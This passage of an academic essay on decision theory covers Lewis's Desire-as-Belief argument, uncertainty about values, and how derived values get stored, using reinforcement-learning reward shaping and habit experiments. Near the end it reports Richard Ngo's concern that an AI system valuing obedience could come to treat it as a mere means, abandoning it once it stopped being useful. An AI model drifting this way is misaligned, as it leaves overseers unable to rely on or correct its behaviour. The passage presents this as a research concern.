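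If beliefs are real in this sense, we still need to know when two sets of numbers describe different beliefs. Edward Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares credence with length, which we can measure in metres or inches, or even on a scale where the numbers for two parts multiply to give the number for the whole. A fixed rule converts each scale into the others. Likewise, multiplying all credences by ten changes only the notation, and so does Lyle Zynda's more surprising proposal to replace each credence p with 9p + 1 and adjust the formula for expected utility to match.

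Elliott requires such a rule to convert credences without reference to utilities, and to allow any credences to be combined with any utilities afterwards. State-dependent rescaling fails this test, so he concludes that John and Jack would have different states of mind. Bolker's transformation fails it too. Ana has a credence of 0.3 in both pain and painless admiration, while Dana's credences are 0.192 and 0.432. No rule could convert 0.3 into both of Dana's credences without taking account of how much Ana values each outcome.

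## Desires that depend on beliefs about what is good

Ana's credences are about what will happen to her, and she has never doubted that admiration is worth having. But someone else may be unsure whether fame would satisfy her, or whether a cause she has served for years is worthwhile. If these doubts are ordinary uncertainty, they belong in the agent's credences, and even the value of a complete outcome might then depend on what she believes.

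### Lewis's thesis

In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis defended the Humean view that people act to serve their desires, using their beliefs as a guide. His opponent thinks that believing something to be good is enough to make a person want it. Lewis stated one version of this view as an equation, the Desire-as-Belief thesis. For every proposition A there is another proposition, written here as Good(A), that A is good, and for every rational agent:

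Des(A) = P(Good(A))

The desirabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 to match credences. If your credence is 0.7 that it would be good for your sister to move abroad, her moving has a desirability of 0.7 for you.

If the thesis were true, an agent's desires could be derived from her beliefs about value, so she would need no separate utility function. Lewis therefore treated it as a rejection of Hume. Bradley and Stefánsson disagree, because the thesis concerns only what rationality requires. A Humean can accept that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about value and still hold that the two are separate states of mind. The thesis also doesn't require objective values, since "good" could mean "would satisfy my considered desires". It sounds reasonable on either reading. The philosopher Graham Oddie suggested that an ideal agent would desire whatever she believes to be good. If Lewis's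 refutation works, no fully rational agent can be ideal in this way.

### The refutation

Suppose Ella has a credence of 0.5 that her town will build a dam, and a credence of 0.5 that building it would be good. She treats the two questions as independent. A friend who knows both answers then tells her that at least one is yes.

| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds the dam, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
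| The town builds the dam, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No dam, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No dam, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ella's credence that the dam would be good has risen to 2/3. Her credence that it would be good given that the town builds it is still 1/2, because her friend ruled out only a case without a dam.

Lewis's thesis gives the dam a desirability of 2/3 now and 1/2 if Ella learns that the town will build it. But under Invariance, learning that a proposition is true does not change its desirability, so 2/3 would have to equal 1/2. Ella must give up the thesis, Invariance, or conditionalizing.

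In general, the thesis and Invariance together require A and Good(A) to be probabilistically independent. Ella met this requirement at first, but no longer did after she learned an ordinary piece of evidence. The only exceptions are trivial, such as an agent who was already certain that at least one of the two propositions was true.

This argument comes from Lewis's second paper, *Desire as belief II* (1996). His first paper used evidence that leaves the agent less than certain. Suppose Ella hears only a rumour, which raises from 0.75 to 0.9 her credence that at least one answer is yes. Her credence that the dam would be good rises to 0.6, but her credence that it would be good given that the town builds it stays at 0.5. Credence in Good(A) is a linear function of her new credence in the rumour, while the desirability of A is a ratio of two such functions, so the two differ in all but trivial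 cases.

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that replacing the equation with near-equality or proportionality would not help. Suppose Ella gives the town only a 1 per cent chance of building the dam. If she learns that the town will build the dam or the dam would be good, or both, her credence that it would be good rises to about 0.99. If she learns instead that the town will build the dam or the dam would not be good, or both, that credence falls to about 0.01. In both cases, her credence that the dam would be good given that the town builds it stays at 0.5.

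### Value hypotheses inside worlds

Invariance follows from Jeffrey's definition as long as the utilities of worlds stay fixed. Lewis argued that they stay fixed even for someone who is unsure what is good, because a world settles everything relevant, including what is good. The agent can therefore value each world by the standard that holds in it, without consulting her own opinions about value.

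He illustrated this with a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He thought he had to call this world good. He believed that pain is not good, so he gave the world negligible credence, but this did not lower its value. Beliefs about what is good would then affect desires in the same way as beliefs about the weather, by changing the probabilities of worlds whose utilities are fixed.

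Bradley and Stefánsson accept, for the sake of argument, that the desirability of a proposition A should be i on the supposition that A is good to degree i. They call this the Principal Moral Principle, by analogy with the rule that credences should match known chances, but deny that it implies Invariance. They argue that a world that settled everything about value would have to settle whether it is good that A is good, and so on, and would finally have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting propositions like that.

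They prefer a framework by Bradley and Christian List, in which each basic possibility is a pair. The first member specifies the ordinary facts, and the second specifies how good those facts are. The framework contains the proposition that rain would be good, but not the proposition that it would be good for rain to be good. This removes the self-referential claims but does not by itself refute Invariance. One can still give each pair a fixed utility equal to the degree of goodness that its second member assigns to its first, and Jeffrey's definition then implies Invariance.

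### Rejecting Invariance

In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014), Orri Stefánsson argued that the assumption conflicts with Jeffrey's theory and with how people do and should think about conditional desirability. In their joint paper, Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who might give up a great deal to make a proposition true while she is unsure whether it is true, but has no reason to give up anything once she knows it is. They find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they lack. If a tautology always has a desirability of zero, so does anything the agent becomes certain of.

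Schwarz replied that this is only a matter of scale, since resetting the zero doesn't change the differences in utility between worlds. He compared arguing over which scale is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Measuring a desire by what someone would pay supports resetting the zero, but measuring it by how happy she would be to learn that something is true supports leaving the zero where it is.

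Rejecting Invariance is therefore compatible with a layer of value that doesn't depend on belief. It also helps the Desire-as-Belief thesis less than it first appears to.

Suppose that the neutral value is always 0.5, and that you are 90 per cent confident that it would be good for a lifeboat to rescue a friend. You then learn that it has rescued her. Her rescue is now certain, so its desirability on the reset scale is 0.5, and by the thesis your credence that it is good must also be 0.5. If "good" has kept its meaning, you have become much less sure that the rescue is good simply by learning that it happened. Learning any other proposition would likewise move your credence in its goodness to 0.5. Rejecting Invariance therefore saves the thesis only if the meaning of "good" changes too.

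The thesis also makes it hard to justify resetting the scale. Bradley and Stefánsson note that it fixes the zero and unit of desirability by assigning 0 to what is certainly bad and 1 to what is certainly good. If those two points stay fixed when the agent learns something, the rest of the scale between them does too.

Causal decision theory offers another way to avoid Lewis's refutation, since its values can change for reasons unrelated to scale, as they did when Jeffrey's smoker learned that he would continue. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested that Lewis's opponent could equate an act's causal value with the credence that it is good. They also suggested that the refutation might apply only to extremely idealised agents. Lewis accepted causal decision theory as a guide to choice, but he thought Jeffrey's formula correctly measured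 how desirable a state of affairs is. Winning a million dollars, for example, is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that the refutation depends on a different false assumption, which one can disprove using principles Lewis accepted.

### Letting "good" depend on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it treats Good(A) as one fixed proposition for all agents at all times. They propose that for each combination of credences and desirabilities, some proposition plays the role of Good(A). When Ella hears from her friend, her credence in the old proposition rises to 2/3, but the sentence "the dam would be good" may now express a different proposition, in which her credence is still 1/2.

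Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it was too easy. If an agent has enough different credences, one of them will always match the desirability of A. If the dam has a desirability of 0.5, the agent's credence that a fair coin will land heads matches it, but the coin has nothing to do with whether the dam is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory". They add that the victory might not be so easy, since a person whose credences take only finitely many values may have desires that match none of them.

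The proposal is more substantial when an ethical theory explains why the meaning changes. G. E. Moore described a subjectivist theory in which calling something good means that the speaker approves of it. On that theory, "this is good" expresses one proposition when Ella says it and another when her neighbour does. On some consequentialist theories, the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own credences, so the proposition that an act is right changes whenever those credences change.

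A familiar objection to theories of this kind is that if Ella calls the dam good and her neighbour denies it, each has only reported an attitude, and what they both say may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people generally assume their minds work alike. A difference in attitude is therefore a sign that Ella or her neighbour has made a mistake or lacks information, which gives them a reason to keep talking.

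This may be a good account of moral conversation, but it does not explain where desires come from. On the subjectivist reading, Ella's belief that the dam is good is a belief about what she already approves of. Her desires make that belief true, so they cannot have come from it.

### Expected goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson have another objection to Lewis's thesis, which does not involve learning. Two of your friends have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save the first, and just as certain about the second. You also think that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one; that is, you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. By the thesis, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be almost 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1. To stay within that limit, your credence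 that it would be good to save each friend could be no more than 0.5. With six friends, it could be no more than one in six.

The same objection applies to the causal version of the thesis and to Hájek and Pettit's version. All these versions use a credence to measure both how sure the agent is that something is good and how good she thinks it is. Ella could be certain that a new bench in the park would be good and still want the dam much more.

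Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that keeps the two apart. Let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then:

Des(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

Suppose Ella thinks that if the town builds the dam, the world will be good to degree 10 with probability 0.3, to degree 4 with probability 0.5, and to degree −5 with probability 0.2. The desirability of the dam is then 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

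If there are only two degrees, 1 and 0, the formula reduces to P(Good | A), Ella's credence that things are good given that the town builds the dam. Lewis's evidence is not a problem here, because this conditional credence was 1/2 both before and after she heard from her friend. But the formula is just Jeffrey's definition of desirability, with worlds grouped by their utility and the word "goodness" in place of "utility". Broome thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what makes one world better than another, as Humeans think.

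Bradley and Stefánsson combine Broome's formula with a fixed value for the tautology, which we can set at 0. When Ella learns that the town will build the dam, the dam's desirability must then fall from 4 to 0, even though her credences given the dam haven't changed. They conclude that the propositions about goodness must change. Worlds that were good to degrees 10, 4 and −5 are now good to degrees 6, 0 and −9, which makes the average, weighted by her credences, 0. They see this as support for Hájek and Pettit's suggestion that goodness depends partly on the agent's attitudes. On a fixed scale, however, the dam's desirability can stay at 4, so the propositions about goodness don't need to change. Subtracting 4 from every degree is the same change of scale that Schwarz described, and it doesn't make any world better or worse relative to another.

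Lewis showed that no fixed proposition can match a conditional credence through every change of evidence. Broome therefore warned against looking for a proposition, "A is good to degree i", whose credence always equals P(Gᵢ | A). Bradley and Stefánsson think such propositions are possible if their content can change. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that even Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's definition once utility equals goodness, so anyone who keeps both that definition and the equality has to give up one of the other conditions.

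### Learning what one values

The good in these arguments could be objective, but people also seem to be uncertain about their own values. Someone might say she thought she wanted to be a lawyer, but now realises she was only doing what her family expected. Remarks like this sound like corrections of a mistaken belief.

On one theory, people have something like a map of their own values, made up of beliefs that they revise as they would any others. Their evidence is reward, which includes feelings such as pleasure and disgust. Suppose someone eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them, so she concludes that they are good. When she hears that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Then she hears that they are healthy. Because she already values health, her opinion of them rises again without any new feeling. Finally, she reflects that any insect in her mouth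 would disgust her, whatever she valued. Her disgust is therefore weaker evidence against escamoles than it seemed, so she partly reverses the judgment she based on it.

Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and it has the same arithmetic as Lewis's refutation. Suppose she feels disgust if and only if eating escamoles goes against her values or she has an automatic aversion to insects. She thinks these causes are independent and gives each a credence of 0.5. When she feels disgusted, she learns that at least one is present, so her credence that eating escamoles goes against her values rises to 2/3. When she then learns that she has the automatic aversion, that credence returns to 1/2. The numbers that refuted the Desire-as-Belief thesis don't produce a contradiction here, because her credence about her values doesn't have to equal the desirability of the aversion.

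A natural objection is that when she tries escamoles for the first time, she learns what they are like to eat, and it is pointless to ask whether she always liked them. A similar objection applies to larger changes. A teenager who believes in a grand cause and later abandons it has usually changed his values as he matured, rather than discovered values he had all along. People also describe their past this way when they say that they used to care deeply about something and no longer do.

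All these descriptions can fit the same change in preference, but they have different implications for how she should have acted beforehand. Suppose a plate of escamoles would be worth 10 to her if she liked them and −10 if she didn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. Ordering them then has an expected value of 0, the same as ordering nothing. If she could try a free sample first, she would order only if she liked it, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This gives her a reason to try the sample, whether she is uncertain about the food or about her values. She would not have this reason if eating escamoles merely created a new taste for them, unless she already cared about satisfying tastes she might have later.

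To distinguish uncertainty about the food from uncertainty about values, we would need someone who knows exactly what the food is like and still wonders whether she values eating it. Such cases are rare with food but more common with careers, friendships and religions. Even then, she may be wondering how she will feel in twenty years, which is a factual question.

Defenders of the theory claim only that people reason as if they had real values to discover, not that such values exist. A reasoner built to believe that everything it observes is part of a simple computer game would form detailed beliefs about objects in the game, even if its input came from a camera in someone's flat. The defenders also compare values to an apple in a computer-generated video. The apple doesn't exist, but a viewer can still make good predictions about it, and if half the screen turns blue, she will blame the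 television.

If there is no fact about what is good beyond a person's feelings, it is hard to tell whether she has made an error about her values or discovered something about them. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it pointless when she is ill. She could decide that illness distorts her feelings, or that she values singing only when she is healthy, and nothing would settle which description is right. The same problem arises with more serious disagreements. Some people are horrified by the idea of a machine that would give them perfect experiences for the rest of their lives, while others would gladly use it. Two people could have had the same feelings all their lives and still draw opposite conclusions about what they value.

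The defenders reply that the two people differ in their priors about their own values, and that many useful quantities remain slightly uncertain whatever one observes. In a standard statistical model of a gas, for example, someone who knew the speed of every particle would still not know the temperature exactly. But those observations leave very little uncertainty about the temperature, whereas observations leave the question of the machine completely open. The machine case is more like the one in which Ana and Beth could never find out whether people's admiration was real, and their priors permanently affected what they wanted. In the machine case, the priors would determine what each of them counts as her own values.

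### Choosing what counts as a question of value

A more general approach represents what an agent might care about as a random variable, a quantity that depends on which world is actual. The random variable divides the worlds into groups, and the agent is uncertain about value to the extent that she does not know which group contains the actual world. Her credences about this may change between decisions, so she can act as if her utility function had changed, even though she is trying to answer the same question each time.

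This approach also limits how far her decisions can work against each other. Her policy (her plan for what to do after each possible observation) must be Pareto-optimal across the groups, meaning that no other policy would be better for one group without being worse for another.

How the worlds are grouped can affect what she should do. Suppose someone who can reliably predict her behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. The coin lands tails. If all the worlds are in one group, she should follow that policy and pay. If the heads worlds and tails worlds are in separate groups, she may either pay or refuse, because paying would help the heads group but hurt the tails group.

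In the second version, the result of the coin toss, which people ordinarily regard as a plain fact, is also a fact about what matters to her. She wants things to go well in the real world, and the coin helps determine which world that is. At one extreme, every fact is a fact about value, and she can disregard possibilities once she has ruled them out. At the other, she has no uncertainty about value and chooses a single policy from the standpoint of her prior. The details of this approach are still unsettled, and it provides no test for which facts belong in the random variable, so someone has to decide how to separate belief from value before applying the mathematics.

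### What remains independent of belief

Suppose Ana begins to wonder whether admiration matters. On one hypothesis it does, and her four outcomes keep their original utilities. On the other it is worthless, so their utilities depend only on pain. Her credence in each hypothesis does not depend on which outcome occurs.

| Outcome | If admiration matters | If it is worthless | Expected value at 50% credence that it matters | Expected value at 90% |
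|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pain and admired | 1 | −5 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Free of pain and admired | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| In pain and not admired | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Free of pain and not admired | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50 per cent confidence, Ana would rather be free of pain and unadmired than in pain and admired. At 90 per cent, she prefers the opposite, although no fact about pain or admiration has changed. Both outcomes used to be complete, because each settled everything she cared about. Now that she is uncertain about what is good, they are incomplete and their values are derived.

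Lewis's approach restores the fundamental layer by including the hypotheses in the outcomes. This gives eight complete outcomes, such as being in pain and admired when admiration is worthless. Each has a fixed utility, and any eight utilities can be combined with any credences, just as any four could. The division between fundamental and derived value therefore survives as a matter of definition.

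But if the utilities always follow the hypotheses, they are no longer particular to Ana. Suppose Beth is sure that admiration is worthless, and both women want whatever is good. They assign the same eight utilities and differ only in their credences. The fundamental layer contains only the aim of pursuing what is good, and everything that would normally distinguish their values has become a difference in belief. If no observation is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other, that difference comes entirely from their priors, and evidence will never remove it.

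Ana does not have to let her utilities follow the hypotheses. She could say that she would hate to be in pain even in Lewis's world, where pain is the only good. Her eight utilities would then reflect what she cares about, and the goodness of an outcome would be one more fact she might or might not care about. This gives the fundamental layer some content, but it means giving up the claim that beliefs about what is good are enough to determine what a rational person wants.

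Even someone who only wants to pursue what is good needs to know how much is at stake on each hypothesis. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, but the utilities on the second are four times as large as in the table. Her expected values for the four outcomes are then −9.5, 2.5, −12.5 and 0. If she kept the original utilities and had a credence of 0.8 in the second hypothesis, they would be −3.8, 1, −5 and 0. The first four values are 2.5 times the second four, so both sets give her the same preferences about pain and admiration. An observer could not tell whether Ana strongly suspects that admiration is worthless or thinks that pain would matter far more if admiration were worthless. A bet on the hypotheses would distinguish these explanations only if the prize were worth the same to her on both hypotheses, and it is hard to see who could decide the winner.

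## Derived values that are stored and not recomputed

Ana stopped wanting to be free of pain as soon as she learned that only pain would bring her admiration. But real people can't recalculate everything they want each time they learn something. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot that has credences and utilities for only 50 independent propositions. To cover every combination of them, the robot would have to store about 2.25 quadrillion numbers and keep updating them.

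An agent can avoid much of the work of recomputing derived values by storing earlier results. A stored value came from the agent's beliefs, but it may stay the same when those beliefs change, as a fundamental value would.

### Mill's example of money

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it can buy. Yet many come to care more about having money than about spending it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. Mill thought the same happens with power and fame, although these also bring some immediate pleasure. He thought that people come to associate money with the many desires it helps satisfy, so that having it becomes a pleasure in itself.

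If people always recalculated their desire for money from its uses, the desire should shrink as those uses lose their appeal. When it grows instead, this suggests that something else now sustains it. The evidence is not conclusive, since an old man who saves more and spends less may be saving out of fear of illness.

Mill also held that people ultimately want only happiness, so he said that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In Chapter III of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objected that Mill contradicted himself by claiming that people desire only pleasure and then admitting that they desire money for itself. The dispute depends on what the miser wants. If he wants the pleasure of having money, his desire for money is still derived, but from a different consequence. If he wants the money whether or not it pleases him, he has acquired a new fundamental value.

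Mill also allowed that people sometimes keep pursuing something from habit after they have stopped desiring it. A man might keep saving money even though neither it nor anything it could buy gives him pleasure.

### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that psychologists also use to model behaviour, has separate quantities for what an agent receives and what it can expect to receive. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives a number, the reward R, at each transition. The return is the sum of all the rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a policy, or plan for choosing actions, is the expected return from that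 state onwards:

V(s) = the expectation of R + γ × V(next state)

Reward is fundamental here because it does not depend on the agent's beliefs about which states lead to which, while value is derived. A whole history of states and actions corresponds to a complete outcome, and its return is the utility of that outcome. The reward for one step is more like the weight of a single feature, such as the 5 Carl assigns to being free of pain.

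Suppose an agent can go from a start state to a middle state and then to an end state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first step brings no reward, and the second brings a reward of 1. The middle state therefore has a value of 1, and the start state has a value of 0.9. The agent has a reason to reach the middle state only because of the reward that follows.

### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can attach a reward to reaching the middle without changing what the agent should do. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

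F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same. In the chain, let Φ be 0.5 at the middle and 0 at the start and end. The reward for the first step becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the reward for the second becomes 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, as before.

The added amounts cancel because the agent gains 0.9 × 0.5 when it enters the middle and loses 0.5 one step later, which the discount reduces to 0.9 × 0.5. Over any complete history, only −Φ(start) remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore moves value between the steps of a history without changing how much better one history is than another. The utilities of complete histories give no evidence that the agent cares about the middle for its own sake, though someone who looked only at the reward for the first step might conclude that it does.

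Unlike shaping, a plain bonus for reaching the middle can keep the agent from ever collecting the prize, much as a miser never spends his money. Suppose the agent receives 0.45 each time it arrives there, loses nothing when it leaves, and can walk back to the start. Collecting the prize is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35, but going back and forth for ever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37. With shaping, walking back subtracts 0.5, so a round trip from the start adds 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

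Ng and his co-authors also proved that shaping by a potential and rescaling all rewards by a positive linear transformation are the only changes that are safe in general. Any other change may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), the guarantee for shaping holds under any transition probabilities. So if an agent with shaped rewards changes its beliefs about where the middle leads, it should still choose as it would with the original rewards.

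### When a stored value outlasts its reasons

An agent that learns from experience can store an estimate of each value and adjust it a little after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α determines how far each experience moves the estimate. The agent does not need to represent which state leads to which, so finding out that a path has closed does not change its estimates until it tries the path.

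Suppose the start also has a side exit that yields 0.3 immediately. Four agents have all learned to go to the middle instead. The way to the prize then closes, so the middle leads only to an empty room, and someone tells the agents this.

| Agent | Going to the middle, before | Going to the middle, after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates from the original rewards | 0.9 | 0 | Side exit |
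| Recalculates from the shaped rewards | 0.9 | 0 | Side exit |
| Relies on stored estimates | 0.9 | 0.9 | Middle |
| Recalculates, with a plain bonus of 0.45 for the middle | 1.35 | 0.45 | Middle |

The agent with shaped rewards stops going to the middle because it would receive 0.45 for entering and −0.5 for leaving, which sum to zero after discounting. The last two agents both still go to the middle, one because its estimate is out of date and the other because it values the middle for its own sake, so their first choice after the news does not show which is which.

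The two agents differ in their later choices. The agent with the bonus never switches to the side exit, whereas the agent with stored estimates switches after four useless trips if α is 0.5. Its estimate for setting out is still 0.9 after the first trip, because it adjusted that estimate before it found the room empty. The estimate then drops to 0.675, 0.45 and about 0.28 over the next three trips.

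Stored estimates can also make a learner appear to have received an extra reward from the beginning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with estimates that are Φ higher. Given the same experiences, the two adjust their estimates by the same amounts. For example, on a first trip along the original chain with α at 0.5, both raise their estimate for setting out by 0.225 and their estimate for the middle by 0.25. They also choose the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for the actions available in a state.

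One learner is rewarded for reaching the middle, while the other only starts out optimistic about it. As with the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, we cannot tell from behaviour whether agents differ in what they value or in what they expect. Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity is harmless if one only wants to find the best policy. It matters if one wants to know what the agent values for its own sake.

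### Experiments with animals and people

Psychologists use similar tests to find out whether animals act on stored values. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a typical experiment, in which rodents learn to press a lever for food pellets, with moderate or extensive training. The experimenters then make the pellets undesirable to half the animals, by feeding them until they are full or teaching them an aversion to the food. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. In the final test, pressing the lever brings no pellets, so the animals cannot learn anything new about its results.

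*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with first discovering that the amount of training matters. Animals respond to the change in the food's value after moderate training, but after extensive training their lever-pressing no longer depends on it. Many later studies, some in humans, have found the same effect. In the two experiments of *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, people who made more use of a model of the task during training were more sensitive to an outcome later losing its value.

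These experiments change how much the animal wants the food but not its beliefs about what the lever does. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes such tests from those that change what leads to what, for instance by blocking a passage in a maze. An agent that stores only values fails both kinds of test, and one that recalculates from a full model passes both.

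Some agents could pass the first kind of test and fail the second. They would store a prediction of how often they will visit each future state, with later visits discounted, and multiply it by the current reward for each state. Researchers call this prediction the successor representation. *Reward Bases* explains that an agent with this representation can work out the new values immediately when rewards change. In the chain, the agent would store the prediction that setting out brings 0.9 of a prize. If the prize becomes worthless, the agent calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 and takes the side exit. If the way to the prize closes, it still calculates 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and sets out as before.

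*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this comparison for people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, in which either the rewards or the final pictures have swapped places. Finally, they choose which opening picture they would rather start from. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the transitions change, and called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A person's derived desire for something may therefore fail to respond to a new belief about where that thing leads, even though the desire would fade at once if the usual result stopped being attractive.

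### Values that apply everywhere

The stored values in these experiments concern levers and pictures, but Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes that people's grandest aims have a similar origin. In his theory, basic values are experiences that feel good or bad by nature, such as food, pain and the admiration of others. Contextual values are things that predict basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values are general rules, such as "conquer land" or "do not lie", that a person selects because following them tends to bring basic values in many settings, and then follows as ends in themselves.

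Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury, and assigns numbers to the chances that each way of life will bring a rewarding experience in each place.

| | Battlefield | Palace | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to spend equal time in each place, conquest offers an average chance of 0.73, and philosophy and luxury each offer 0.37. He chooses conquest and then pursues it even in the palace, where he rallies the nobles although drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli suggests that such rules evolved because they save people from assessing every situation separately. The loss in the palace is small compared with the effort saved. If Alexander learned he would spend the rest of his life there, recalculating would favour luxury, but the rule might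 still keep him planning campaigns.

Rigoli thinks people select their ultimate values unconsciously and are aware only of the resulting desire. Hume's method of asking a man for his reasons until he has no more would therefore stop at the desire for conquest, even though that desire came from a calculation about admiration and other rewards. Rigoli's numbers are illustrative, not measured. The best evidence he cites is that animals will work for tokens they have learned to associate with food, even when their actions never lead to food.

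A different picture comes from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, which concerns how an AI system could learn what people value. He argues that most human values follow from more basic ones through expectations about cause and effect. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

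Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with regard to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o does not occur. For example, Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would reduce her risk of flu from 0.2 to 0.05. The expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so the impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be zero.

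This structure lets an observer predict values that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He complains that a utility function leaves out why someone values an outcome. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated could wrongly conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding.

De Font-Reaulx's formula describes values that follow a person's current beliefs, so it would mislead an observer about Alexander in the palace. He supports the formula by citing many neuroscience studies in which calculations of expected value best explain motivation. But the research on habits is also based on models of expected value, and it indicates that some of the values that guide behaviour are out of date. To predict someone's desires, we may need to know what they believe now and when they last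 worked out those desires.

### Old values as cases of simpler ones

Money and conquest begin as means and become ends. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes a process that can turn ends into means. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone with ordinary moral intuitions starts out valuing honesty, fairness and kindness for their own sake, and comes to see them all as means of increasing welfare.

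Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping the values they already have. An agent who comes to value honesty as a means to welfare may therefore hardly change her behaviour, because honesty usually does increase welfare and she can store it as a rule instead of calculating the effects of each lie. A difference appears when following the rule doesn't have its usual effect on welfare. Ngo notes that many Westerners have come to treat avoiding harm as the basis of morality, and are much less likely than other people to condemn acts that break a taboo but hurt nobody, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it.

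Ngo also describes how values can become narrower. An agent that wants resources in general, but spends a long time where money is the only resource, may end up wanting only money. This simplification would produce Mill's miser even if money never became pleasant to him. Ngo's main concern is that AI systems might systematize their values in harmful ways. A system that had valued obedience for its own sake could begin to treat it as a means to something else, and its behavior would not visibly change until obedience stopped being useful. He argues mainly from analogies with people and from general features of machine learning. He also doubts that motives divide clearly into terminal and instrumental ones.

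An old value can also persist in which options an agent considers. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer sees any significance in separating meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself which of the two to have. She might never consider a cheeseburger, although she has no objection to one and would enjoy it. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former religious life. One could also say that she has kept only a habit of thought. Either way, she has updated her desires for the options she considers to fit her new beliefs, but not the list of options itself. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an act does not depend on how an agent divides up the possibilities, so an ideal agent would not have this problem.

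### Which tests still work

Suppose a miser learns that he will spend the rest of his life on an island with no shops, while his fortune stays safely in the bank. If he immediately stops caring about the balance, he wanted money for what it could buy. If he still cares, he may value money for itself, or he may be relying on a stored value. Telling him that his banknotes were no longer legal tender would be a poor test, because they would no longer be money, and even someone who loved money for itself might lose interest in them.

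Time helps separate the two explanations, as it did for the agents in the chain. After some years on the island, a stored value should fade as he finds that a larger balance brings him nothing. But if his balance still gives him pleasure, the desire will last, and we would have to remove the pleasure as well to tell whether he wants the money for itself.

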